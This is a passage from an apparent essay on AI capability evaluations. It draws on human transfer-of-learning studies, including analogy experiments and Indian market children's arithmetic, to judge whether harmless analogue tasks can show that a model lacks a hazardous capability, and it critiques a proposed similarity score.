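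A hint can remove the need to notice the connection between two tasks. Evaluators who want to show that a model is dangerous have to keep hints small, since a generous one may give away the solution. Evaluators arguing that a model lacks a capability can give generous hints, because if it still fails after being told which method to use, the failure wasn't due to overlooking that method. People don't always need to see the connection, however. Taatgen describes a study by Day and Goldstone in which people first learned to control a ball swinging between two elastic bands, which helped them with a later task of stabilising a city's population. Day and Goldstone credit the gain to people reusing parts of a mental model rather than to any explicit comparison of the two tasks.

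Bransford and Schwartz argue that most transfer studies underestimate people because they test *sequestered problem solving*, in which a person gets one attempt at a new problem, without reference material, feedback or a chance to revise. They prefer to measure *preparation for future learning*, which is how well earlier experience equips someone to learn what the new problem requires.

Their main illustration is an experiment by Kay Burgess, who asked fifth-graders and college students to plan the recovery of their state's bald eagles. Both groups produced unworkable plans. When she asked what they would want to know to learn more, the children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, whereas the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had caused their decline. In a later version, only one school principal, who had taught biology, produced a workable plan. When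 asked how they would learn to solve the problem, the principals began searching online and named people who might know. Schwartz and colleagues write that the principals were making headway when the workshop ended.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the workshop ended before anyone could see whether the principals' good questions would lead to a recovery plan. But the distinction helps to explain why psychologists have disagreed so much about whether transfer is rare. The text-editing participants, who could learn as they went, showed transfer of 60% or more. In studies of analogy, most people got one attempt and most failed. Schwartz and colleagues also point to studies of skill in which earlier practice hindered people on the new task at first but helped them after several attempts.

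An attacker can give the model manuals, tell it what went wrong and ask again. An analogue that allows one attempt without documents may therefore miss an ability that would emerge after an hour of such help. The remedy is to let the model search, retry and receive feedback on the analogue, and to record whether it improves as well as whether it passes. Ten failures of the same kind are stronger evidence of inability than ten failures that each come closer to success.

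### Nine dimensions of distance

None of these theories provides a way to measure the distance between tasks. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci attribute the long dispute about far transfer to researchers comparing "apples and oranges", since one study might change the subject matter and another the place or the time. They classify studies along nine dimensions, three for the content that transfers and six for the context.

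The table applies their dimensions to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked with a harmless virus for eight weeks. The hazardous counterpart is similar work on a dangerous virus by people who intend harm. The placements on each dimension are rough judgements.

| Dimension | Meaning | The trial compared with its hazardous counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| *Content:* learned skill | How general the knowledge is, from a fixed procedure to a broad principle | Near: similar laboratory procedures |
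| *Content:* performance change | The kind of improvement sought, such as speed, accuracy or a better approach | Near for single steps, far for a complete project |
| *Content:* memory demands | Whether the person must only carry out an action, or must also recognise or recall which action fits | Far: researchers set the tasks, but a plotter must work out what to do next |
| *Context:* knowledge domain | The subject | Near: virology in both |
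| *Context:* physical context | The place | Far: a stocked laboratory against whatever a plotter can obtain |
| *Context:* temporal context | The time between learning and use | Unclear: a plotter's schedule is unknown |
| *Context:* functional context | The purpose of the activity | Far: approved research against an attempt to do harm |
| *Context:* social context | Whether people work alone or with others | Unclear: a plotter may have accomplices |
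| *Context:* modality | The format, such as writing, speech or work by hand | Near: hands-on work in both |

Meta's multiple-choice questions would be near the hazardous task in subject but far from it in modality. Anyone who calls either analogue "close" to the hazardous task has to specify the dimensions on which it is close.

Distance between tasks can also help an evaluator argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The trial is far from the hazardous task in memory demands and physical context because the researchers made the trial easier, so novices who failed it with a model's help would probably do no better on the hazardous task. Distance weakens this argument only where it makes the analogue harder, as when a written test measures a skill that people normally use by hand.

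According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci think transfer is most likely when the learner goes from a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task makes few demands on memory.

The taxonomy does not weight its dimensions, so transfer that is near on four and far on three cannot simply be called "medium". Barnett and Ceci think a single figure for far transfer is misguided for much the same reason. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but the critical conditions for many of the main questions remain untested. Researchers also still disagree on terms. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* criticizes the inconsistent use of "context", which means the physical surroundings in research on memory, the constraints of the task in research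 on movement, and the similarity of materials or mental operations in research on education.

The weights may also differ for language models. The room in which a person learned something can affect how well she remembers it. For a model that only writes text, the room matters mainly through the person it is helping. Functional context may matter more, because a model may refuse a request or answer it differently if the purpose looks harmful.

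### A similarity score for analogues

Vaccaro and colleagues sketch a way to combine the dimensions into a single number, as part of their proposal for checking analogues. They want to predict *uplift*, the ratio of people's performance on a harmful task with AI help to their performance without it. They would rate every task on the same features, calculate how similar the analogue and the hazardous task are, and convert the similarity into a probability that uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

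They use 18 features, each rated in their example between 0 and 1. Four describe mental demands (complexity, expertise, type of reasoning and time horizon). Six describe fields of knowledge, such as chemistry, biology and programming. Four cover resources, including tools and coordination, and the last four cover risk: how detectable the task is, how reversible, how large its effects could be and how immediate. If $p_k$ and $t_k$ are the ratings of the analogue and the target on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that experts give the feature, the similarity is

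$$S(p,t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k\, t_k}{\left|\sum_k w_k\, p_k\right|\,\left|\sum_k w_k\, t_k\right|}.$$

A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1, then turns similarity into the probability that the analogue is valid:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_0 - \beta_1 S}}.$$

In their worked example, the analogue is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials that could serve harmful ends. They report a similarity of 0.78. With $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$, which they assume for illustration, the probability of validity is 0.88.

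The formula is flawed because rescaling the weights changes the similarity. Doubling every weight doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, which halves the similarity without changing any feature's relative importance. The paper refers to a set of biosecurity weights but does not print them, so readers cannot reproduce the 0.78, though they can use the printed ratings to try other weights.

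| Method | Similarity | Probability of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.78 | 88% |
| Printed formula, every weight 1 | 0.06 | 70% |
| Printed formula, every weight 1/18 | 1.08 | 92% |
| Ordinary cosine, equal weights | 0.90 | 90% |

The cosine is the standard measure of similarity between two lists of numbers. It divides their dot product by the square root of each list's sum of squares, so it cannot exceed 1 and does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Vaccaro and colleagues may have intended a similar measure.

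Even with the cosine in place, the illustrative curve hardly distinguishes similar tasks from dissimilar ones. It gives an analogue a 68% chance of validity if it has nothing in common with the hazardous task (a similarity of zero) and a 91% chance at a similarity of 1. This is a fault of the assumed values, which researchers could replace by fitting the curve to data.

Better data would not fix two other problems with cosine similarity. It ignores overall size, so two tasks get a perfect score of 1 even if one is rated exactly half as high as the other on every feature. It is also symmetric, so it cannot distinguish an easier analogue, which an inability argument needs, from a harder one.

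The features also describe only loosely what a task involves. In the worked example, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features for mental demands, knowledge and resources, and the cosine similarity over those 14 is 0.99. Yet designing a protocol and planning how to acquire materials take different steps, and Singley and Anderson would probably have found few rules in common. Nearly all of the measured difference comes from the four risk features. An analogue has to differ on those to be harmless, and it is unclear why a task's detectability should affect whether someone who can do one task can do the other.

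Vaccaro and colleagues also set two different standards for a good prediction. In the main text, an analogue should reach an $R^2$ above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction, meaning it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. In the appendix, the minimum is a correlation of 0.25, whose square is about 0.06, so an analogue could count as valid while leaving 94% of the variation unexplained. Compared with always guessing the average, an $R^2$ of 0.25 reduces the typical prediction error by about 13%, and a correlation of 0.25 reduces it by about 3%. Even the stricter standard would leave an evaluator with a wide margin of error when predicting a catastrophic capability.

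The procedure for checking the curve is also incomplete. In it, researchers would measure uplift on many analogues and their targets, then compute one correlation across all the pairs. But the curve requires a separate result for each pair, and a correlation can't be computed from one pair's two measurements. Researchers would have to test several models or groups of people on every pair.

Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an example and say that experiments and domain experts should determine the features, their definitions and the weights. Those experiments would have to use safe target tasks, which differ little in how much harm they could do. The experiments would therefore provide almost no data for weighting the risk features, where the analogue and the hazardous task differ most.

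## Laboratory experiments on transfer in people

Vaccaro and colleagues' similarity score would need data on how often a result on one task holds for another. Psychologists have gathered related data on people since the nineteenth century, mostly by teaching volunteers one task in a laboratory and testing them on a different one. To apply their results to an inability argument, one can treat the practised task as the hazardous task and the tested task as the analogue. If practising one task barely improves performance on the other, a model could have learned the hazardous task well and still fail the analogue.

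### Test, train, retest

In the standard design, an experimenter tests people on task B, trains them on task A, and tests them on B again. People may do better the second time because of the training or because they have seen the test before. The experimenter therefore needs a *control group*, people who take both tests of B without training on A. Transfer is the amount by which the trained group's gain exceeds the control group's.

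In the 1930s M. C. Barlow used this design to test whether lessons in abstracting, analysing and generalising would help people to interpret fables. College students who took the lessons rose from 7.93 correct answers to 9.81, a gain of 1.88. Students who had no lessons gained 0.59, so transfer accounts for only 1.29. Among schoolchildren, the trained group gained 2.07 and the control group gained nothing. When Barlow retested some of the children a year later, the untrained ones had caught up, with 5.81 correct answers to the trained children's 5.72.

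This design can show that practice on A causes improvement on B, at least for those people and that amount of practice. It can't show whether people who are good at A also tend to be good at B for other reasons. Evaluators see only a model's score on B and have to work backward to what it learned beforehand, usually with no untrained copy for comparison.

### Judging areas and marking words

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth published three papers of experiments under the title *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In the experiment they described most fully, people estimated the areas of pieces of paper cut into various shapes, with only a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 sq. cm to help them. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 sq. cm, guessing each area and immediately checking the true figure. After one to two thousand guesses, they estimated the areas of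 the original pieces again without feedback.

The table gives each person's average error after the practice as a percentage of the error before it, so a figure below 100% is an improvement.

| Person | Rectangles like those in practice | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. | about 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

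Everyone except Be. did better on the rectangles than on the other shapes. The median error fell by about half on rectangles and by about a fifth on other shapes, and two people became worse at judging other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth thought Be. had noticed a constant bias in his or her guesses and corrected for it, a habit that works for any shape. They counted such a habit as an identical element shared by the two tasks.

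Accuracy depended on feedback as well as shape. E. B.'s average error on a set of rectangles was 0.4 sq. cm at the end of practice, when E. B. could check each answer, and 4.1 sq. cm on rectangles of the same sizes in the final test, without feedback. For five of the six people, the error without feedback was roughly three to ten times as large as with it. The task had hardly changed, but people lost much of their skill when they could no longer check their answers. A model may likewise lose some of its ability when an evaluator gives it only a list of questions.

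Thorndike and Woodworth then asked whether even judging rectangles was a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 sq. cm for rectangles of 41 sq. cm but only 3.1 for rectangles of 42. In seven of this person's 90 pairs of neighbouring areas, the error jumped by more than twice the expected amount, and they calculated a 12% probability that chance alone would produce so many such jumps. The probability was far lower in four of the six series of judgements they examined. They concluded that people can sometimes judge one size well and the next size badly.

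The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each of the two errors is based on ten guesses, and the measure of error squares each mistake, so large mistakes dominate it. If nine guesses were as good as those at 42 sq. cm and the tenth was off by about 17 sq. cm, the error would double from 3.1 to 6.2. Their formula for chance variation may therefore have underestimated how often such jumps occur.

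The area experiment had only six people and no control group. The missing control group probably doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because any gain from repeating the test would have made transfer look larger than it was. The small number of people is a more serious problem, since their errors ranged from 19% to 175% of the original.

Thorndike and Woodworth used a rough control group in their third paper. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests of marking words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words and the letter A. Eight others took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. On the second attempt they took 95%, 91% and 86% of their original times, though they missed more words. In a related experiment, one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut their time on that task by 30%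 and halved their errors. Their time for marking other parts of speech fell only from about 43 minutes to 41, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments "rough" and said that they could demonstrate only general tendencies. They also acknowledged that their tests measured ability at one moment, and so would have missed any improvement in how quickly people learned the new task. Bransford and Schwartz took up this limitation much later.

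Practising one task sometimes makes another harder, too. In the 1930s R. W. Bruce had people memorise pairs of nonsense syllables, such as *req–kiv*, and then learn new pairs. A new pair with a similar cue and the same answer, *reb–kiv*, was easier to learn than an unrelated pair, while one with the same cue and a different answer, *req–vor*, was harder. If this applies to models, the worst analogue would look like the hazardous task but require a different action at some step. For example, a model that has memorised a dangerous organism's requirements might make mistakes with a harmless one that needs a different growing temperature.

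### Teaching the principle

Judd's 1908 study of underwater targets seemed to show that an explanation could produce transfer that practice alone did not. Light bends as it leaves water, so a submerged target is not where it appears to be. One group of fifth- and sixth-grade boys learned the theory of this bending (refraction), and another group did not. Both groups threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water and did about equally well. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys without the theory made large and persistent errors, while the others adjusted quickly. But Judd did not report how many boys took part or how many throws they needed.

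In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tested the same idea on 90 eighth-grade boys and did publish the figures. They found darts hard to aim and prone to bounce off the water, so the boys fired an air gun instead. A third received no explanation, a third read an explanation of refraction, and a third read the same text with an extra sentence saying that deeper water shifts the image further. Each boy fired at a target six inches under water until he hit its centre three times in a row, then did the same at two inches. The table shows the average number of shots up to and including the first of those three hits.

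| Group | Six inches | Two inches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

The explanation helped modestly at both depths, whereas Judd had found a benefit only at the second. At two inches, the boys with the fullest explanation needed 1.40 fewer shots than the boys with none, a difference about 2.3 times its standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from testing a limited number of boys). Those with the plain explanation needed 0.66 fewer, which could easily be chance.

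Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory aids transfer, but the last column gives little support for that. All three groups needed about three fewer shots at the second depth, so the explanation seems to have made the boys better at the task overall without helping them transfer more skill between depths. The second problem may also have been easier, since no group started at the two-inch depth, where the image was displaced by about one inch, compared with about three inches in the deeper water.

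A minor finding may be the most useful one for evaluators. Only four of the 90 boys solved the first problem with their first shot, but all 90 eventually mastered it. A test that allowed only one shot would have failed 86 boys who needed only a few more tries to find where to aim. They learned during the test by seeing their own misses, without a teacher.

### Knowing the solution and not using it

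In the best-known experiments on analogy, people often failed to use a solution they had already read. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants had found this answer, both with prompting.

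Gick and Holyoak had students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The story's surface features have nothing to do with medicine, but its structure is almost the same as that of the tumour problem.

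In the first experiment, students who read a story were told to try to use it as a hint. All ten who read about the divided army proposed the converging rays, and none of the ten who read no story did. The experimenter talked with the students as they worked, which might have steered them towards the answer. In a second experiment, students worked alone from a booklet, and 76% of those with the closely matching story found the solution, according to Davies's (2003) summary of the paper.

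Later experiments left the hint out, and the success rate dropped sharply. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* gives rounded figures for this work and for the follow-up by Gick and Holyoak (1983), *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*.

| What people received | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 10% |
| The story, but no hint to use it | 30% |
| The story and a hint to use it | 75–92% |

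In a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison and again found that a hint made people significantly more likely to give the analogous solution.

The hint told people only that something they had already read was relevant. So most of those who failed without it had the knowledge and the ability to adapt it, but did not connect the two problems. Gick and Holyoak found that people could also adapt the story from memory, after learning it along with two unrelated ones.

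These rates give a rough estimate of the miss rate in people. Suppose that anyone who solves the problem with a hint counts as able to solve it, and that everyone who solves it without a hint would also solve it with one. Then 75% to 92% of people are able, but only 30% solve it without a hint, so the unhinted test misses 60% to 67% of able people. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, if the miss rate were 60%, a model that failed the test would have a 14% chance of being capable, compared with 20% before the test.

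Weak elicitation can hide a model's ability in much the same way. An evaluator who asks a question once, in an unfamiliar form, and records a wrong answer is like an experimenter who gives people the tumour problem without hinting that the story about the general is relevant. But the students had read one relevant story a few minutes earlier, whereas a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so the students' miss rate can't be used to estimate a model's.

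Giving a good hint is also harder for an evaluator than it was for Gick and Holyoak, who knew which story contained the answer, because an evaluator usually doesn't know what the model has learned. The most direct hint would name the hazardous task that the analogue imitates, but the model may recognise the subject as dangerous and refuse, and the evaluator may not want to describe the dangerous method.

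One hint may not be enough. In the first experiment, the instructions told everyone to use the story, but three of the ten students found the converging rays only after a reminder. One of the three had proposed repeated doses of weak rays and doubted that they would work. When the experimenter suggested returning to the story, the student noticed that the general had divided his army and immediately proposed weak rays from several directions.

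Other students recognised the connection but couldn't apply it. Some read a different ending, in which the general finds one road without mines and sends the whole army down it. The matching solution is to send strong rays down the oesophagus, an open passage to the stomach. One student worked out that the doctor needed a single safe route but could not think of one in the body. A student who fails after a hint may therefore lack a piece of ordinary knowledge that a second attempt or a reference book would supply.

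A hint can also mislead. In another ending to the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the students who read that ending, 80% suggested some kind of operation to clear a path for the rays, compared with 43% of the other students. The problem had ruled out operating. Evaluators who give a model hints should therefore also test it without them and count its best result.

### The same puzzle with a different story

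The radiation problem tests whether people apply what they have learned, but a change of story can also make a problem harder for people who have learned nothing relevant. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon showed this with versions of the Tower of Hanoi in *Why are some problems hard?* (1985). All the versions had the same structure, with the same number of possible positions and the same number of moves to the solution, but some took people 16 times as long to solve, on average, as others.

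People found the rules of the hard versions difficult to keep in mind. In some of the monster puzzles, for instance, the monsters make their globes shrink or grow instead of passing them to one another, and the solver has to work out whether each change is legal. Kotovsky and colleagues concluded that people could plan ahead only after they had learned the rules well enough to apply them without much effort. Until then, the rules took up the memory people needed for planning.

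An evaluator can't tell how difficult an analogue is from its structure alone. If one version of a puzzle takes two minutes and another takes 32, a person given ten minutes would look competent on the first and incompetent on the second. Replacing dangerous materials with harmless ones might introduce awkward rules, which could make the analogue harder than the hazardous task even though every step matches. The first premise of the inability argument, that the analogue is no harder, would then be false. Evaluators could check for this by timing people on both versions of a task that is safe in both forms, and could let the model practise the analogue's rules before the test begins.

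The same versions may not be hard for language models, because the puzzles strained people's short-term memory and a model can usually refer back to the written rules. But for models too, difficulty needs to be measured rather than assumed.

### From algebra to physics, but not back

Transfer can also depend on which of two tasks a person learns first. Bassok and Holyoak demonstrated this in *Interdomain transfer between isomorphic topics in algebra and physics* (1989), using two topics that students meet in different lessons. In algebra, an arithmetic progression is a sequence that rises by a constant amount, and its last term is

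$$a_n = a_1 + (n-1)d,$$

where $a_1$ is the first term, $n$ is the number of terms and $d$ is the constant step. In physics, an object that speeds up at a constant rate has a final speed of

$$v_f = v_i + at,$$

where $v_i$ is its starting speed, $a$ is its acceleration and $t$ is the time. If a theatre has 12 seats in its first row and 3 more in each row behind, the tenth row has 12 + 9 × 3 = 39 seats. A car that starts at 12 metres per second and gains 3 metres per second every second is moving at 39 metres per second after nine seconds.

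Bassok and Holyoak gave algebra and physics word problems to high-school and college students who had studied only one of the two topics. Students who had learned arithmetic progressions usually recognised, without being told, that the same method would solve the physics problems, but students who had learned the physics topic almost never applied its method to the algebra problems.

A likely reason is that algebra lessons apply one formula to many subjects, such as savings, seats and stacks of cans, so students learn that the subject doesn't matter. Physics students learn the formula as a fact about speed and acceleration, and a problem about theatre seats involves neither. If so, the range of examples matters more than how abstract the formula is.

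Similarity between two tasks is not enough to explain the result, because a symmetric score, such as the cosine discussed in the previous section, would be the same from algebra to physics as from physics to algebra. To estimate a miss rate, evaluators need to know how well skill transfers from the hazardous task to the analogue. If they measure transfer only from harmless practice to a more specialised task, they may measure the easier direction and overestimate how reliable their test is.

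The asymmetry is worrying for an inability argument if models learn dangerous procedures as the physics students learned their formulas, in one narrow setting.

### The dispute over whether transfer is rare

After more than a century of experiments, Detterman (1993), in *The Case for the Prosecution*, argued that transfer hardly ever happens. He wrote that reviewers are "in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs". One of his main objections was that people who are told to use an earlier story are following an instruction, so their success is no evidence that people transfer what they know on their own. By that standard, the success rates of 75% and above on the radiation problem do not count, and the 30% who solved it without a hint after reading the story are only a modest improvement on the 10% who solved it without the story. He advised teachers to teach people exactly what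 they need to know.

Other psychologists reply that low rates of transfer reflect how people learned the material. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to promote transfer. Someone who compares the fortress story with another story that has the same solution is more likely to notice their shared structure and recognise it in a third problem. Gick and Holyoak found this in 1983. Adding a summary, a statement of the principle or a diagram to a single story did little to help people, but reading two stories often led them to describe the general solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also found more transfer among people who described that solution better in writing. These psychologists agree with Detterman, though, that people seldom connect examples from different fields that look unalike without being prompted.

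The two sides therefore disagree less about the results than about which conditions matter. Detterman's strict standard suits schools, which want pupils to use what they learned years later without a reminder. But an evaluator arguing that a model lacks a capability should count success with a hint as success, because an attacker can tell the model which method to use.

Detterman's conclusion still implies that a capable model could easily fail a single unhinted test, which is a problem for developers who rely on one. His critics' findings suggest ways to reduce that risk. An evaluator can give the model hints and repeated attempts during a test, but cannot have it compare examples while learning, because the model has already finished most of its learning by then.

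People transfer a technique best when they have seen it in many contexts, and a model has probably seen common techniques that way. Instructions for a rare and dangerous procedure may appear in only a few texts, all on the same subject, so the model would be more like someone who has read one story about a general. If models resemble people in this respect, harmless analogues will be least reliable for the rarest hazardous tasks.

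## Field studies and training trials with people

The students who solved the tumour problem had read one story a few minutes earlier, whereas people who use a skill for a living have practised it for years, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Some researchers therefore test such people at work on what they do every day. Others run training trials, in which some people follow a programme for weeks or years while a comparison group does not. Field studies are closer to an evaluator's problem because they show how a well-established skill holds up on an unfamiliar test. Training trials are better at showing that practice itself caused a change.

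### Arithmetic at the market stall

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. A researcher posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same researcher gave each child a formal test using the same numbers and operations, partly as word problems and partly as plain calculations. The children correctly answered 98.2% of the 63 questions at the stall, 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the plain calculations.

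The children also used different methods in the two settings. At the stall they mostly added in their heads. One boy of about 12, asked the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, worked out that three cost 105, six cost 210, nine cost 315 and ten cost 350. On paper the children tried to follow the routines from school and often confused the steps for addition with those for multiplication. The formal test always came second, so any benefit from having seen the numbers before would have narrowed the gap. But five children are too few to estimate how common such a gap is.

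In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in India, with 1,436 children who worked in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi and 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

In Kolkata, researchers dressed as ordinary shoppers bought two goods from each of 201 children, in odd quantities so that the child could not answer from memory. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out both prices (16 and 21 rupees), add them, and give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note. Most children wrote nothing down. If the total was wrong, the shopper asked the child to check it. Each child served three pairs of shoppers, and each time between 95% and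 98% of the children had the right total by their second attempt.

One pair of shoppers then revealed who they were and gave the child a standard Indian test of basic arithmetic. Only 54% could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers, and only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Most had been taught both at school, since only 13% had left before the end of the grade that covers division. Hearing similar problems read aloud did not help. After two attempts, 43% of the children could do the spoken subtractions, and only 3% could solve a spoken division. The 400 market children in Delhi did as well at selling as those in Kolkata, but 51% passed the subtraction test and 15% the division test.

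The pupils had the opposite strengths. The table gives results from the last and largest round of the study, in Delhi. The pupils sold plastic goods at a pretend stall, with a time limit and no paper. In the shopping story, a boy goes to the market with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and he buys 450 grams, and tomatoes cost 90 rupees a kilogram and he buys 200 grams. The child has to say how much money the boy has left (137 rupees).

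| Task | Market children | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Selling goods and giving change | 85% | 10% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Shopping story, first attempt, no paper | 36% | 1% |

In an earlier round, Banerjee and colleagues gave pupils paper and unlimited time at the pretend stall, and 51% to 69% of them got each total right. But they worked slowly. Some solved 24 × 8 by writing out eight 24s and adding them, or by counting tally marks, and the average pupil wrote 102 numbers over all the exercises. Banerjee told MIT News in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* that they "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

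Many market children simplified the numbers instead. For 11 × 43, they would take 10 × 43 and add another 43. When Banerjee and colleagues asked the children how they had worked out an imaginary sale of their own goods, 44% described rounding or splitting up a number in this way. School methods of multiplication and subtraction rely on the same grouping by tens, so the market children were using the principle behind the written procedures they failed at.

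### How many capable children the school test missed

The market study is the clearest human case of false reassurance. An examiner who had only the school test would have concluded that about half of the children in the study could not do the arithmetic needed to run a stall. Evaluators who use a harmless analogue are in a similar position, except that they cannot then test the dangerous capability itself to find out whether they were wrong.

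These figures give a rough estimate of the miss rate. Subtraction is the fairer of the two tests because sellers subtract to give change but never do long division. In Kolkata, 46% of the children failed the subtraction test, and at most 5% could not handle a given sale. If every child who failed at selling also failed the test, the test missed 43% of the capable children. If none of them did, it missed 48%. The same calculation for Delhi gives 47% to 51%. The school test therefore missed about half of the capable children, slightly worse than the invented miss rate of 0.40 at which a failed test only halved the probability that a model was dangerous.

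Of the roughly 92 children in Kolkata who failed the subtraction test, at least 82 could handle a sale. The proportion is this high because the researchers chose children who already did such arithmetic every day, so nearly all of them could do it. An evaluator could not assume that nearly all AI models have the capability being tested. The miss rate, meaning the share of children able to handle a sale who failed the test, is more useful for comparison because it leaves out children who couldn't do the task.

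Banerjee and colleagues thought the calculations in a sale were, if anything, harder than those on the school test, because each sale involved several operations in a row. The school test was therefore probably no harder than the real task, as the inability argument requires of an analogue, yet half of the capable children failed it.

Evaluators might hope to get better results from an analogue that looks more like the real task. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by asking the Delhi children about imaginary sales that moved step by step away from what each child sold. The children could use paper and correct one mistake.

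| Imaginary sale | Market children | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| The child's own goods at the usual price | 96% | 96% |
| The child's own goods at a new price | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus a second item | 69% | 96% |
| One unfamiliar item, priced in an unfamiliar unit | 63% | 95% |
| Two unfamiliar items, priced in an unfamiliar unit | 61% | 94% |

Some of the decline among market children reflects the extra operations that a second item requires. Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids this problem, because both involve one item at a new price. Market children did 25 percentage points worse in the fourth row, where the item was unfamiliar and the unit changed from kilograms to pieces, or the reverse. The pupils did about equally well on both, so the fourth-row problem was not much harder in itself. An analogue that changed only the price would have missed few capable children, but one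 that also changed the product and the unit would have missed more than a third.

A test that closely imitates a real task can still miss many people who can do that task. The shopping story describes the same transaction that market children carry out, but only 36% solved it at the first attempt, although 85% could manage a real sale. The story therefore missed more than half of those who could sell. This may be because a child at a stall can see the goods and work out one price at a time, while a child who hears the story has to remember five figures.

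### Why the children failed, and the limits of the comparison

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar problems make market children abandon the method they are good at. Only 4% used pen and paper for an imaginary sale of their own goods, compared with 29% for two goods in familiar units, 41% for two goods in unfamiliar units and 58% for plain calculations. On this view, the school format made the children use written procedures they had never properly learned. If AI models behave similarly, an analogue could not only fail to bring out a model's skill but also prompt the model to use a weaker method.

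Hints made no statistically significant difference to the children's accuracy. When the researchers suggested thinking of a plain calculation as a market problem, accuracy changed by −2 percentage points, and when they suggested rounding, it changed by +1. In the tumour experiments, by contrast, a hint more than doubled the success rate. The college students in those experiments probably lacked only the connection between two problems, whereas the children would have had to give up a method they associated with schoolwork. Evaluators should therefore not assume that one well-chosen hint removes the effect of an unfamiliar format.

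The sale and the school test differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the failures. At the stall the children handled real goods at prices they knew and talked with a customer who asked them to check a wrong answer, while the test used written symbols. Banerjee and colleagues also marked prices more generously in Delhi, where sellers often round. If the exact price was 35.5 rupees, they also accepted 30, 35, 36 or 40. They describe no such allowance for Kolkata, where the children did just as well, so generous marking explains little of the gap.

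The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Only one child in the first Delhi round used a calculator, and 2% had help from someone else at the stall. Paying 10 rupees for each correct answer made no detectable difference. To test whether nerves explained the results, the researchers gave some children market problems before the plain calculations and spoke encouragingly to others. The children who began with market problems reported less stress, but neither treatment raised subtraction scores. The results rule out gains of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), but not smaller ones.

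The best-controlled comparison produced the smallest gap. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues gave market children addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, some as plain calculations and some set in a concrete situation. The children solved 64% of the plain problems and 72% of the concrete ones. Wording alone therefore probably explains only part of the much larger difference between their performance in sales and on school tests. The rest may come from the choice of operations, the written format or the setting. This uncertainty does not affect the estimated miss rate, which counts a capable child's failure whatever the reason.

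School and market skills overlapped somewhat. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe's study of Brazilian children who sold sweets, sellers who had been to school made limited use of their school mathematics at work. In Delhi, market children who were still in school did almost twice as well on plain calculations as those who had left, but no better on the shopping story. Families may have kept the stronger students in school, so the difference in plain calculations may not come from schooling alone.

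Any comparison between market children and pupils has the same problem, because nobody assigned children at random to work in a market, and parents may put a child who is quick with numbers in charge of the stall. The pupils had also completed about one more grade on average. The estimate of the miss rate avoids both problems because it compares the same children on two tasks, but the study cannot show how much of the market children's skill came from practice.

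### Brain training

Training trials can separate the effect of practice from these differences between people. Researchers have run hundreds of trials of *cognitive training*, demanding mental exercises meant to improve general abilities. Many programmes target working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. Their designers expect better working memory to improve reasoning, language and schoolwork, much as believers in formal discipline expected Latin to strengthen the mind.

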